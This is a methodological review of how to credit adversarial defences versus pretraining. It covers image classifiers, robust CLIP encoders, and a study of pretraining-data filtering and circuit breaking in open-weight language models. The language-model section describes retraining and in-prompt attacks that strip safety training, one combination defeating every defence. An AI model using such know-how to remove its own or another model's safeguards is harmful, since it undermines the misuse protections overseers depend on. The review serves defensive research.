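When a defence is applied by fine-tuning, a run trained from scratch shows whether the defence depends on the pretrained weights. DiffPure and the off-the-shelf version of certified smoothing require no training when added to a classifier, so they have no starting weights to vary. Giving the denoiser random weights would only destroy the image.

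Training a new denoiser from random weights on CIFAR-10 would largely recreate the existing one, which learned from the same images, so the result would measure how much scores vary between training runs. Training the classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10, as in the certified experiments with the WideResNet, is more useful because it shows whether the system can work without outside data. Swapping a component shows how far the score depends on a particular classifier or denoiser, but it may change the data, architecture and size together.

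Purification can still be tested with a two-by-two comparison of a standard classifier and an adversarially trained one of the same architecture, each with and without the diffusion model. Nie and colleagues found that combining purification with adversarial training improved robustness, but they computed gradients with the adjoint method. Repeating the test on all four combinations with exact gradients would show whether the diffusion model makes an already robust classifier more robust, which none of the nine earlier defences did.

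## A benchmark of 1,440 fine-tuning configurations

The experiments so far compared a few networks at a time, and their results often changed with the architecture or the starting weights. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet et al., August 2025) tests many such combinations with one procedure. Robustly pretrained networks took the top three places after five epochs of full fine-tuning and also under linear probing, but the best of them came ninth after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. Much of this reversal comes from how the paper ranks networks and from differences in their pretraining data.

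### The configurations

Heuillet and colleagues fine-tuned 40 pretrained backbones with two losses and three protocols on six datasets, for a total of 1,440 configurations. The backbones cover 19 architectures with 5 to 90 million weights. Most were pretrained with standard supervision on ImageNet-1k or a larger set such as ImageNet-22k, some were pretrained on captioned or unlabelled images, and five were pretrained adversarially on ImageNet-1k. The protocols were full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs.

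The six datasets are small, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each. Five contain photographs of everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets and cars respectively, and the sixth contains satellite images. Every run trained against a ten-step ℓ∞ attack at 4/255. The tests used clean images, three kinds of attack (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, which limits the sum of all changes) and common corruptions such as blur and snow.

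The program updated the weights once per 1,042 images. The flower dataset has 1,020 training images, so five epochs give about five updates. Five epochs on CIFAR-10 with the same batch size would give about 240.

### The TRADES loss

Classic adversarial training uses only the attacked version of each image. TRADES, the other loss in the benchmark, uses the clean version too. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the fact that a network can fail on an attacked image for two reasons. It may misclassify the original, or it may classify the original correctly but have a class boundary within the attacker's reach. TRADES has one term for each kind of error:

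$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

Here f(x) is the network's class probabilities for the clean image x, and x′ is the attacked image. The cross-entropy CE is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class y. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much the attack changes the probabilities, and β sets the weight of this term.

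Suppose a network that chooses between cat and dog gives a cat picture a 90% probability of being a cat, and the attack lowers this to 60%. The cross-entropy on the original picture is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so the TRADES loss is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.46 with β = 6. The loss in classic adversarial training would be 0.51, the cross-entropy on the attacked picture. The divergence does not depend on the true label, so it is zero even if the network gives both pictures the same wrong answer with the same confidence.

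The weight β makes a large difference. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Xing and colleagues reported 49.1% robust accuracy with β = 1 and 56.6% with β = 6, while clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.9%. Classic adversarial training scored 47.0% under the same attack. Rice and colleagues later found that most of the gain over classic adversarial training with β = 6 disappeared once both methods could stop early.

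Heuillet and colleagues fixed β at 1, because classic adversarial training has no equivalent setting and tuning β would have given TRADES an advantage. They also generated x′ by maximising the cross-entropy for both losses, whereas the original TRADES maximises the divergence. Both choices make the comparison fairer, but the results apply to a modified TRADES with a low weight on robustness.

### Ranks and sums

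Each configuration has 30 accuracies per protocol, one for each pairing of a dataset with a type of test. The paper combines them in two ways. The Borda score, borrowed from voting theory, treats each pairing as a voter who ranks all the configurations, and a configuration gets one point for every place it stands above the bottom. The sum score adds up the accuracies, so dividing it by 30 gives the mean accuracy. The two can disagree, as in this invented example with three tests:

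| Network | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Borda score | Sum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 51% | 40% | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 1.52 |
| B | 60% | 50% | 80% | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 1.90 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 30% | 0 | 0.70 |

Network A has the highest Borda score because it leads by one percentage point on two tests, although B is 40 percentage points ahead on the third. Borda scores also depend on which other networks are compared, as *Learning More Universal Representations for Transfer-Learning* (2017) points out. If a fourth network scored 55%, 45% and 60%, A and B would tie at 7 Borda points each without any change in their accuracies.

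Networks with neighbouring ranks can differ greatly in accuracy. In the linear probing results, EfficientNet-B0, a small network trained with TRADES, came 10th of 80 on Borda with a mean accuracy of 1.8%, which is what random guessing would give. Swin-B came 11th with 26.7%. This is probably because attacks can't change the answers of a network that gives every picture the same label, so it outranks accurate networks on any test where attacks reduce their accuracy to zero.

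Both scores also give every test the same weight, so attacks count for 60% of the total and clean accuracy for 20%. A user with different priorities might get a different winner. *BenchScope* (2026) randomly reweighted six language-model benchmarks and found that the top model changed in 38% of trials, or 12% when the weights stayed close to equal. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reviews research that treats benchmarks as elections, including an analysis that found a trade-off between having diverse tests and having a stable ranking.

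### Robust pretraining and the fine-tuning budget

These are the winners by Borda score under each protocol:

| Protocol | First place | Its mean accuracy | Best rank of a robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 5 epochs | ConvNeXt-T, robust pretraining, TRADES | 20.2% | 1 |
| Linear probing, 50 epochs | DeiT-S, robust pretraining, classic | 30.4% | 1 |
| Full, 50 epochs | ConvNeXt-B, supervised ImageNet-22k, TRADES | 66.0% | 9 |

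Heuillet and colleagues conclude that robust pretraining is clearly best when resources are limited. This makes sense, because a robustly pretrained network that is frozen or barely changed can keep its robustness, while one with standard pretraining has to acquire it during fine-tuning. Ngnawé and colleagues found a delay in learning, so the standard network may not start learning the new task within five epochs. But the top-ranked configurations under the two protocols that need less compute produce poor classifiers, with less than half the mean accuracy of the top-ranked 50-epoch configuration.

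The robust ConvNeXt-B ranked ninth, but it was the best of the backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1k alone. All eight configurations above it used backbones pretrained on more data. The same architecture with standard ImageNet-1k pretraining ranked tenth, 0.7 points behind in mean accuracy.

Five architectures appear with both standard and robust pretraining on ImageNet-1k, which allows a closer comparison. The table gives the gain from robust pretraining in points of mean accuracy, calculated from the published sum scores and averaged over the two losses.

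| Architecture | Full, 5 epochs | Linear probing | Full, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 12.2 | 12.6 | −7.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | −8.9 | −3.8 | −0.7 |
| DeiT-S | −7.1 | 19.0 | 15.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 10.2 | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| ViT-B | −4.4 | −6.8 | −11.3 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 |

Only ConvNeXt-T follows the paper's overall pattern, in which robust pretraining helps with linear probing and the shorter full fine-tuning but hurts after 50 epochs. Under all three protocols, robust pretraining helped ResNet-50 and harmed ViT-B. On average, it helped with linear probing and made little difference to full fine-tuning of either length.

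Some of these runs had clearly failed. After five epochs of classic adversarial training, the robust ConvNeXt-B had a mean accuracy of 3.2%, so its score reflects the training more than the pretrained features. The pairs also aren't perfectly matched, because four of the five robust backbones came from Singh and colleagues, who used different training recipes from those used for the standard versions.

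The paper recommends linear probing as a low-compute way to predict which configurations will do well after 50 epochs, because the two sets of scores correlate, especially with TRADES. Linear probing would be a bad way to choose between robust and standard pretraining for ConvNeXt-T, where the sign of the difference reverses.

The effect of more pretraining data also depends on the architecture. With TRADES and 50 epochs, replacing ImageNet-1k with ImageNet-22k raised ConvNeXt-B's mean accuracy by 11.2 points, but lowered ConvNeXt-T's by 1.8, ViT-S's by 3.0 and ViT-B's by 11.0. The best overall configuration therefore ranks first because of its combination of architecture and data, and the pretraining data alone would be a poor guide for choosing another network.

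### Crediting the loss

The benchmark's cleanest comparison is between the two losses, because Heuillet and colleagues applied both to every backbone with the same training attack, datasets and tuning time. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, TRADES had the higher sum score on 34 of the 40 backbones.

| Backbones | Number | TRADES ahead | Average gain in mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (5–10 million weights) | 7 | 5 | 6.5 points |
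| Medium (25–30 million) | 14 | 11 | 8.0 points |
| Large (80–90 million) | 19 | 18 | 9.6 points |
| Convolutional | 16 | 13 | 7.3 points |
| Attention-based | 18 | 15 | 7.3 points |
| Hybrid | 6 | 6 | 15.4 points |

The paper reports that the advantage of TRADES grows with network size, and these pairs support that. It also reports that convolutional and hybrid networks benefit most and that the two losses are equivalent for attention-based networks, but in these pairs attention-based networks gained as much as convolutional ones. The paper's statistical test compares group averages of the Borda score without using the pairing, so large differences between backbones can hide a fairly consistent gain from TRADES.

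The effect of the TRADES loss varies far more between individual backbones than between groups. TRADES raised the mean accuracy of CoaT-tiny, a small hybrid, by 32.6 points and lowered that of the robust ResNet-50 by 6.5. Studies that each tested the loss on only one of these backbones could have reached opposite conclusions, because each would have measured the loss together with its interaction with that backbone. To credit the loss in general, researchers need to test it on a range of backbones and report the spread as well as the average. Part of the spread in these results may be due to chance or poor tuning, because each figure appears to come from a single training run per dataset.

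Heuillet and colleagues also suggest that robust backbones do better when fine-tuning uses a different loss from pretraining. All five robust backbones had classic adversarial pretraining, so "a different loss" always means TRADES, which was also better for most standard backbones. Testing the idea would require a backbone pretrained with TRADES. The statistical evidence is also weaker than reported. The best robust configuration used a different loss on five of the six datasets, and the paper reports a p-value of 0.041 for this result. But half of the robust configurations switched loss, so the chance of a switch being best on any one dataset should be 50%, and the probability of this happening on five or more of the six is 7/64, or 11%. The reported p-value is what a 40% chance per dataset would give.

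### Equal time and equal trials

The benchmark tuned each configuration separately for 140 minutes on one GPU. A small network can finish many more trials in that time than a large one, and a five-epoch trial takes about a tenth as long as a 50-epoch one.

The number of trials matters because the best result tends to improve with more attempts. If one setting in ten works well, five random trials have a 41% chance of finding one and twenty trials have an 88% chance. Equal time may therefore have put the large networks at a disadvantage, including the robust ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B. Heuillet and colleagues argue that equal time reflects the limits practitioners face. That is a good reason to use it when choosing a network on a fixed budget, but equal trials are better for finding out what the pretrained weights contribute.

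*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) reached the same conclusions whether it set tuning budgets in trials or in computing time. But the optimisers it compared took about the same time per update, whereas the networks here differ in size by a factor of up to 18. *Show Your Work* (2019) offers a way to avoid the choice by plotting the expected best validation score against the number of trials. Researchers can estimate this curve from a random search they have already run. If one network leads at every budget, the tuning rule can't explain its lead.

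The validation scores were noisy too. The tuning program used a quarter of each validation set, which leaves 63 images for the satellite dataset.

### What the benchmark leaves out

None of the 1,440 configurations starts from random weights, so the benchmark can compare one kind of pretraining with another but can't measure how much pretraining adds or whether TRADES would help as much without it. A from-scratch run might do very badly with so little training data, but that result would still be useful, and adding synthetic images to the training data could make the test fairer.

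Comparisons between groups of backbones mix several causes. All seven small networks had ordinary supervised pretraining on ImageNet-1k, while many of the large ones were pretrained on far more data, so the large networks' lead reflects both size and data. The paper groups such differences at the 90% confidence level, which carries a higher risk of false positives than the usual 95%. It also treats backbones as independent observations, although many share an architecture or a pretraining set.

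The robust accuracies are probably too high. Heuillet and colleagues used AutoAttack, but their program seems to run only one of AutoAttack's four attacks on each test image, rotating through them. Normally, an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The scores therefore aren't comparable with those on RobustBench, and a network that masks gradients would benefit because the gradient-free attack is used on only a quarter of the images.

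For their benchmark, John and Behmanush fine-tuned three networks pretrained on ImageNet on four datasets, using only clean images, and then attacked them. They tested no defence and trained no network from random weights, so the study can't separate the effect of a defence from that of pretraining. It reports only the lowest and highest accuracy over perturbation bounds from 0.001 to 0.5. At 0.5, no classifier can beat guessing, so accuracy on ten classes should fall to about 10%. One network's lowest accuracy on handwritten digits was 69.6% under PGD but 10.2% under the single-step attack, which suggests that PGD wasn't working properly.

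## Vision-language and language models, where training from scratch is costly

Few research groups could afford to train models much larger than those in the benchmark from scratch. OpenAI trained CLIP, which matches images with captions, by going through 400 million captioned pictures 32 times. Adversarial training would multiply the computation required, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) points out that even research on reducing that computation had mostly kept to small networks and datasets.

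Cost aside, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat CLIP's pretraining with a defence added, because OpenAI kept the training images private. Training from random weights on a small dataset wouldn't help much either. CLIP is useful because it can recognise classes it was never fine-tuned on, and a network that has never learned to connect images with words can't do that with or without a defence. Both scores in the random-weights row of the two-by-two comparison would be close to guessing.

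Researchers who do run pretraining therefore tend to ask instead whether a defence works better during pretraining or after it. One group has tested this for CLIP and another for language models.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. To classify a picture x, a user writes a caption t_k for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the class whose embedding points in the direction closest to the picture's:

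$$\hat{k}=\arg\max_{k}\;\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big).$$

This is called zero-shot classification, because the user can add a class without training on any pictures of it.

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao et al., 2022) introduced TeCoA, which fine-tunes CLIP on adversarial images so that it matches each one to the caption of its true class. TeCoA raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. In the two-by-two comparison, this gain is R₁₁ − R₁₀, the effect of the defence on a pretrained model.

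TeCoA's original training settings make it a weak baseline for later methods. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) explains that Mao and colleagues trained for ten epochs against a two-step attack with a bound of 1/255, and that a later group got better results with a different optimiser and two epochs against a ten-step attack. If a new defence beats only the original version, the original settings might explain its lead.

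That later group was Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*. They identified two problems with TeCoA's loss. It uses only the captions of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so fine-tuning can distort the embeddings of everything else. It also depends only on the direction of an embedding, so the length can drift, which harms larger systems that use the embeddings directly. Their alternative, FARE, needs no captions or labels. If φ_orig is the original encoder and z an attacked version of x, its loss is

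$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The new encoder learns to give an attacked picture the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean version. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that this also protects zero-shot classification. If fine-tuning moves a picture's embedding by a distance d, its cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most 2d divided by the length of the original embedding. A shift of 5% of that length therefore changes the similarity by at most 0.1.

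FARE has no from-scratch version, because the pretrained encoder, φ_orig, supplies the training targets. If φ_orig had random weights, the network would learn to reproduce meaningless embeddings. An ablation can therefore swap in a different pretrained encoder, but it can't remove pretraining.

The comparison between FARE and TeCoA is well controlled. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the same CLIP encoder with each loss, on the same ImageNet images, for two epochs against the same ten-step attack. They then put each encoder into OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, two systems that describe images and answer questions about them, without retraining either system.

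| Encoder's training bound and system | FARE's lead on clean pictures | FARE's lead at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255, OpenFlamingo | 5.0 | −1.4 |
| 2/255, LLaVA | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| 4/255, OpenFlamingo | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 4/255, LLaVA | 9.8 | 2.3 |

On average across two captioning and two question-answering datasets, FARE consistently scores higher on clean pictures. Under attack, the difference is small, and whether FARE scores higher or lower depends on the language model attached to the encoder.

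### Adversarial training from the start

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a new model, ΔCLIP, from scratch on adversarial images. They compared it with the TeCoA and FARE encoders that Schlarmann and colleagues had trained at 4/255. They tested all three with the same two 100-step gradient attacks at 4/255, on 1,000 images from each dataset.

| | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
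|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | After pretraining | After pretraining | During pretraining |
| Image encoder | ViT-L | ViT-L | ViT-H, about twice as many weights |
| Final picture width | 224 pixels | 224 pixels | 336 pixels |
| Pretraining data | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | DataComp-1B, a web collection |
| Data for adversarial training | ImageNet | ImageNet, no labels | DataComp-1B |
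| Pictures seen in adversarial training | 2.6 million | 2.6 million | 5.76 billion |
| Training attack | 10 steps, 4/255 | 10 steps, 4/255 | 2 to 4 steps, 4/255 and then 8/255 |
| Compute for adversarial training | 0.2% of CLIP's pretraining | 0.2% of CLIP's pretraining | About a week on a TPU v4-512 pod |
| ImageNet, clean / robust | 74.9% / 42.5% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| Mean of nine other datasets, clean / robust | 47.8% / 23.3% | 56.6% / 23.8% | 73.0% / 56.3% |

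ΔCLIP's lead of 17.5 points on ImageNet is about eight standard errors, so sampling error can't explain it. The lead is also striking because the other two models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. On the nine other datasets, ΔCLIP's robust accuracy was more than double theirs, and its clean accuracy matched the original CLIP's 72.7%. The one exception was satellite images, where ΔCLIP scored 5.0%, lower than both of the other two.

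These scores show that a robust CLIP can keep its general abilities, but not that adversarial training works better at the start than at the end, because almost every row of the table contains another possible explanation. Larger networks tend to benefit more from adversarial training, and ΔCLIP's last training stage used twice the perturbation bound of the test. Its training also included machine-written captions and an extra captioning loss, which Wang and colleagues found improved both clean accuracy and robustness in early experiments.

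The pretraining data alone can change these scores a lot. Wang and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP, an undefended model with the same type of image encoder as OpenAI's but different training pictures. It scored 89.6% on the Cars dataset, where OpenAI's model scored 77.9%, but 46.5% on a set of difficult ImageNet-style photographs, where OpenAI's model scored 70.8%. ΔCLIP's largest gain was on Cars, where it scored 88.0% under attack and FARE scored 12.7%. The training pictures probably account for some of that 75-point gap. ΔCLIP also lost only 3.7 points to the attack on Cars, compared with 14.8 on ImageNet, which is surprising for a task that requires telling similar cars apart. A gradient-free attack would help rule out gradient masking.

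ΔCLIP's image encoder and the fine-tuned encoders probably differ mainly in how much of their computation went to adversarial images, rather than in total computation. By a rough count of training passes, image patches and weights, ΔCLIP's encoder used about 500 times as much computation for adversarial training. But the fine-tuned encoders had already been through OpenAI's long pretraining, which brings their total to a similar level.

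Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on ImageNet makes the encoder overfit to ImageNet because the images aren't varied enough. If the problem is the data rather than the timing of adversarial training, adversarial fine-tuning on DataComp-1B might work nearly as well as adversarial pretraining.

Someone could test this by repeating ΔCLIP's three training stages, of 5.12 billion, 512 million and 128 million pictures, with clean pictures in the first stage and attacked ones in the other two. The architecture, data and losses would stay the same. If the result matched ΔCLIP, adversarial training could start as late as the last 11% of the pictures. If it fell short, the cause would be either the late start or the smaller number of attacked pictures, and a longer second stage could help to separate the two.

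Wang and colleagues trained ΔCLIP's text encoder on clean data beforehand and kept it frozen, so only the image encoder learned from attacks, and it did so throughout training. Because a CLIP text encoder normally learns alongside an image encoder, a clean counterpart to ΔCLIP's image encoder may already exist. Adversarially fine-tuning that counterpart would provide much of the missing comparison between starting from scratch and starting from pretrained weights.

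#### A second defence on top

Wang and colleagues also used adversarial training when they taught LLaVA to answer questions about pictures, so their results form a small grid of encoders and later defences. The scores are for 500 VQAv2 questions under attack at 8/255.

| Image encoder | Ordinary instruction tuning | Adversarial instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.0% | Training collapsed |
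| FARE | 20.7% | Not reported |
| ΔCLIP | 41.1% | 52.4% |

With ΔCLIP, the later defence added 11.3 points at this bound but only 1.4 at 4/255, and it lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points. Wang and colleagues interpret the collapse with the original CLIP as a sign that adversarial pretraining is important, but the gradual bound that fixed Ngnawé and colleagues' failed runs might have prevented this collapse too. The FARE cell would be more informative, because if adversarial tuning worked from FARE's encoder, the later defence would need a robust encoder but not an adversarially pretrained one.

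### Filtering what a language model reads

For language models, the most complete experiment of this kind tests a defence against misuse rather than against altered pictures. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it, which easily undoes most safety training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving a hazardous subject out of the training data makes a model harder to misuse. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons, then added another defence to some of them.

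Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first stage used 500 billion tokens from web pages, and the second used 50 billion that included more scientific and instructional text. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the first stage and 9.4% in the second. The weak filter was the same in the first stage, but in the second a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored many of them. Training on filtered data repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the number of tokens the same for every model.

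The later defence, circuit breaking, trains small additions to the network that scramble its internal processing of hazardous text but leave its processing of other text unchanged. A second version adds latent adversarial training, which perturbs the network's internal values to provoke the unwanted behaviour and then trains against it.

#### What each contrast isolates

The unfiltered and filtered models have the same architecture, training length and settings, so comparing them isolates the effect of the removed text. Comparing a model with and without circuit breaking isolates the effect of that later defence for one kind of pretraining. Comparing all four models gives the interaction between filtering and circuit breaking.

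Pretraining is itself the defence under test in this experiment. Every model is pretrained, and the rows differ only in the pretraining data. The design resembles a comparison of standard with robust pretraining. It can't show how circuit breaking would work without pretraining, but that question would make little sense, since a model with random weights has no knowledge to suppress.

O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test of harmless questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25% on both versions, and lower scores are better for safety. EleutherAI's page for the released models, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*,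 gives the scores before any attack. Each cell shows the multiple-choice score, then the score when the model rates each answer separately.

| Training text | No later defence | Circuit breaking | Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% / 36.3% | 29.5% / 29.1% | 27.4% / 24.4% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% / 24.4% | 25.0% / 26.1% | 27.8% / 24.0% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% / 26.8% | 25.5% / 26.8% | 30.0% / 23.9% |

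On the multiple-choice test, the strong filter alone lowered the score by 7.6 points and circuit breaking alone by 13.5. Together they lowered it by 18.0, which is 3.1 less than the sum. The unfiltered model scored only 18.0 points above guessing, so the two defences together brought it down to chance, 25.0%, and could not be expected to lower it further. The overlap therefore does not show how the two defences work, and it is only about one standard error.

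On the other version of the test, the strong filter alone lowered the score to chance level, so circuit breaking had nothing left to remove. The resulting overlap of 8.9 points is about three standard errors, but it is another floor effect.

The evidence for the effect of filtering itself is stronger. A much lighter filter, which removed 0.9% of the documents in the first stage and 2.0% in the second, lowered the average of the two scores from 39.7% to 33.7%. The heavier filters lowered it to about 30%. Scores on four tests of general ability averaged 56.1% without filtering and 55.5% with the strong filter.

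O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether filtering had merely left the models with less practice at multiple-choice questions. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 more documents in that format. Both models' scores rose by about two points, and the gap between them stayed just under ten points.

#### Credit under attack

How much protection comes from filtering the pretraining data, and how much from defences added later, depends on the attack. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on text about the removed subject, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with only the later defences. Even retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon defeated circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Circuit breaking had looked better on the multiple-choice scores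 before attack, although it was the weaker defence against retraining.

The result reversed when the prompt already contained the relevant information. Filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones, but filtered models with circuit breaking did worse. The main results for this test don't include a model with circuit breaking but no filtering, so we can't tell whether filtering contributed to that protection. An attack that combined retraining with information in the prompt defeated every defence.

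O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps isn't a large amount of retraining. They expect attackers to struggle more with collecting good hazardous text than with paying for computing. Their measurements give only a lower limit on what a better attack could recover.

One full training run for *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100s, and the contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation. The paper's 2026 conference version gives its main limitation as its narrow setting, which covers one model size, one subject and multiple-choice questions.

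### Partial substitutes

Most groups can't afford to train a control model from scratch. They can run cheaper experiments instead, but each answers only part of the question.

#### Several base models

The easiest option is to apply the same defence to several pretrained models. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight ways of adversarially fine-tuning CLIP and also includes tests on a second base model, CoCa. If a defence helps both models, its benefit doesn't depend on one set of weights.

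But both models learned from captioned pictures, so a defence that relies on something such training always provides would pass this test and still fail on models trained differently. The two also differ in size as well as pretraining, so either could explain a change in the benefit. It helps to include base models that have the same architecture but different training data, as OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP do. Even then, the experiment measures only how the effect of the defence varies among pretrained models, and extending that trend to a model without pretraining is a guess.

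#### Successive checkpoints

Researchers can also apply a defence to checkpoints saved at different points in one model's pretraining, which keeps the architecture and data source the same and varies only the amount of training. EleutherAI has released 101 checkpoints for each of its pretraining-stage models, roughly one for every five billion tokens. It has none for its models with circuit breaking, because O'Brien and colleagues applied that defence only to finished models. Researchers could apply circuit breaking to the earlier checkpoints at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining.

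Circuit breaking would appear useless on the earliest checkpoints, because a model with almost no knowledge of biology already scores 25%, which is the floor. Checkpoints from the middle of a run also differ from finished models trained on the same number of tokens, since their learning rate hasn't yet fallen to its final value. And because all the checkpoints come from one run, with the same random seed and text, they can show whether more of the same pretraining changes the effect of a defence, but not whether different pretraining would.

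#### Small models

Small models make the full two-by-two comparison practical. Training compute grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model with a tenth of the weights, trained on a tenth of the tokens, needs a hundredth of the compute. At that scale, a run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 156 GPU-hours, and a group could train each version several times to measure the variation between seeds.

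An interaction found in a small model may not hold in a large one. Small models may learn too little for a knowledge filter to matter, or lack the capacity for adversarial training. Running the comparison at three or four sizes would show whether the interaction grows, shrinks or changes sign, though the trend might not continue at larger sizes.

Results from O'Brien and colleagues suggest caution when comparing models of different sizes. They tested two models with 1.7 billion weights from another group, one of which had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Filtering made that model only slightly more resistant to retraining, and it made the model more vulnerable to some prompts. They suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge but not general tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. This is plausible, but the smaller models also differed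 from the larger ones in their training data and, unlike them, had learned to follow instructions. Testing the explanation would require comparing the removal of specific knowledge with the removal of toxic content in models of the same size with the same later training.

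## Recurring confounds and reporting failures

Experiments on large models lack a from-scratch run because of the cost, but most of the cheaper image experiments also lack an important run. The table compares the eight cases, with separate rows for the two experiments on large models.

| Case | What varied | What else changed | Missing run | Adequate attack? | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
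| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | ImageNet or random weights | Architecture, normalisation, mixup, learning rate, schedule | Pretrained network that matches the from-scratch one | No | High AutoAttack scores don't require ImageNet weights |
| Robust ImageNet pretraining | Robust or random weights | Stopping point, schedule, probably architecture | From-scratch network stopped at its best checkpoint | Yes | A gain of perhaps 1.5 to 3 points on CIFAR-10, not 11.6 |
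| Pretraining on the target images | No, standard or robust pretraining | Computation, possibly how far each network had overfitted | From-scratch network chosen by robust accuracy | Partly; AutoAttack covered only the ensemble | Adversarial fine-tuning provides nearly all the robustness |
| Convolutional stems | Stem, and pretrained or random weights | 100 extra clean epochs for some networks | From-scratch network with heavy augmentation | Yes | The stem's benefit depends on the weights, network and attack |
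| Robust and standard weights | Weights, and clean or adversarial fine-tuning | Possibly the pretraining data | Adversarial training from random weights | Partly; ten-step PGD | Robust weights contribute more than clean fine-tuning suggests |
| Test-time defences | Defence on or off | Running time | Same defence on matched standard and robust classifiers | Only in the re-evaluation | None of nine defences improved an already robust classifier |
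| 1,440 configurations | Backbone, loss and protocol | Pretraining data, number of tuning trials | Any network with random weights | Doubtful | TRADES helps most backbones after long fine-tuning |
| Robust CLIP | Adversarial training during or after pretraining | Data, model size, image size, training attack | Clean pretraining on the same data, then adversarial fine-tuning | Partly; no gradient-free attack | A robust CLIP can keep its general abilities |
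| Filtered language models | Filtering and circuit breaking | Almost nothing | Circuit breaking alone, with hazardous text in the prompt | Partly; limited retraining | Filtering resists retraining far longer than circuit breaking |

Five of the nine rows lack a well-trained network that starts from random weights. Ensemble Everything Everywhere includes a from-scratch network but no matching pretrained one. Testing with a strong attack also does not guarantee a fair comparison. The scores for robust ImageNet pretraining held up well under stronger attacks, but most of the gain credited to pretraining disappeared once the baseline stopped training at the right time.

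### Which result each failure flatters

The same few mistakes recur across these cases. Some make the defence look better than it is and others favour the pretraining.

| Failure | Usually flatters | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal networks or schedules | Neither consistently | The run with the better settings gains |
| Weak or overtrained baseline | Whatever the baseline lacks | A bad from-scratch run flatters pretraining; bad plain adversarial training flatters a new defence |
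| Undeclared extra data | The defence | Readers credit the defence with the effect of the extra images |
| Test images in the pretraining set | Pretraining | Only the pretrained network has trained on them |
| Failed run used as a control | Pretraining | Training fails more often from random weights |
| Weak attack on one run | The defence | Defended networks are harder to attack properly |
| Few test images or a single seed | Neither, before selection | Chance errors go both ways, but favourable ones are more likely to reach print |
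| Contributions that depend on order | Depends on the interaction | If the parts reinforce each other, the last one added gets more credit; if they overlap, the first one does |

The damage from overtraining a baseline varies too much for a standard correction, so a researcher who suspects that an old baseline trained for too long has to run it again. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, the rise in robust error between the best checkpoint and the end of training ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 points on ImageNet, both under ℓ2 attacks.

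Weak attacks are just as hard to correct for, because even an attack designed for a particular defence can be far too weak. Zhang and colleagues strengthened their attack in stages when they re-evaluated Ensemble Everything Everywhere on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack had left robust accuracy at 61.8%, and ordinary 500-step PGD lowered it to 54.0%. Transferring adversarial images from a copy of the model without CrossMax lowered it to 32.6%, averaging the gradient over the defence's random noise to 27.5%, and further tuning to 11.3%. Without that final tuning, the reported robust accuracy would have been more than twice as high.

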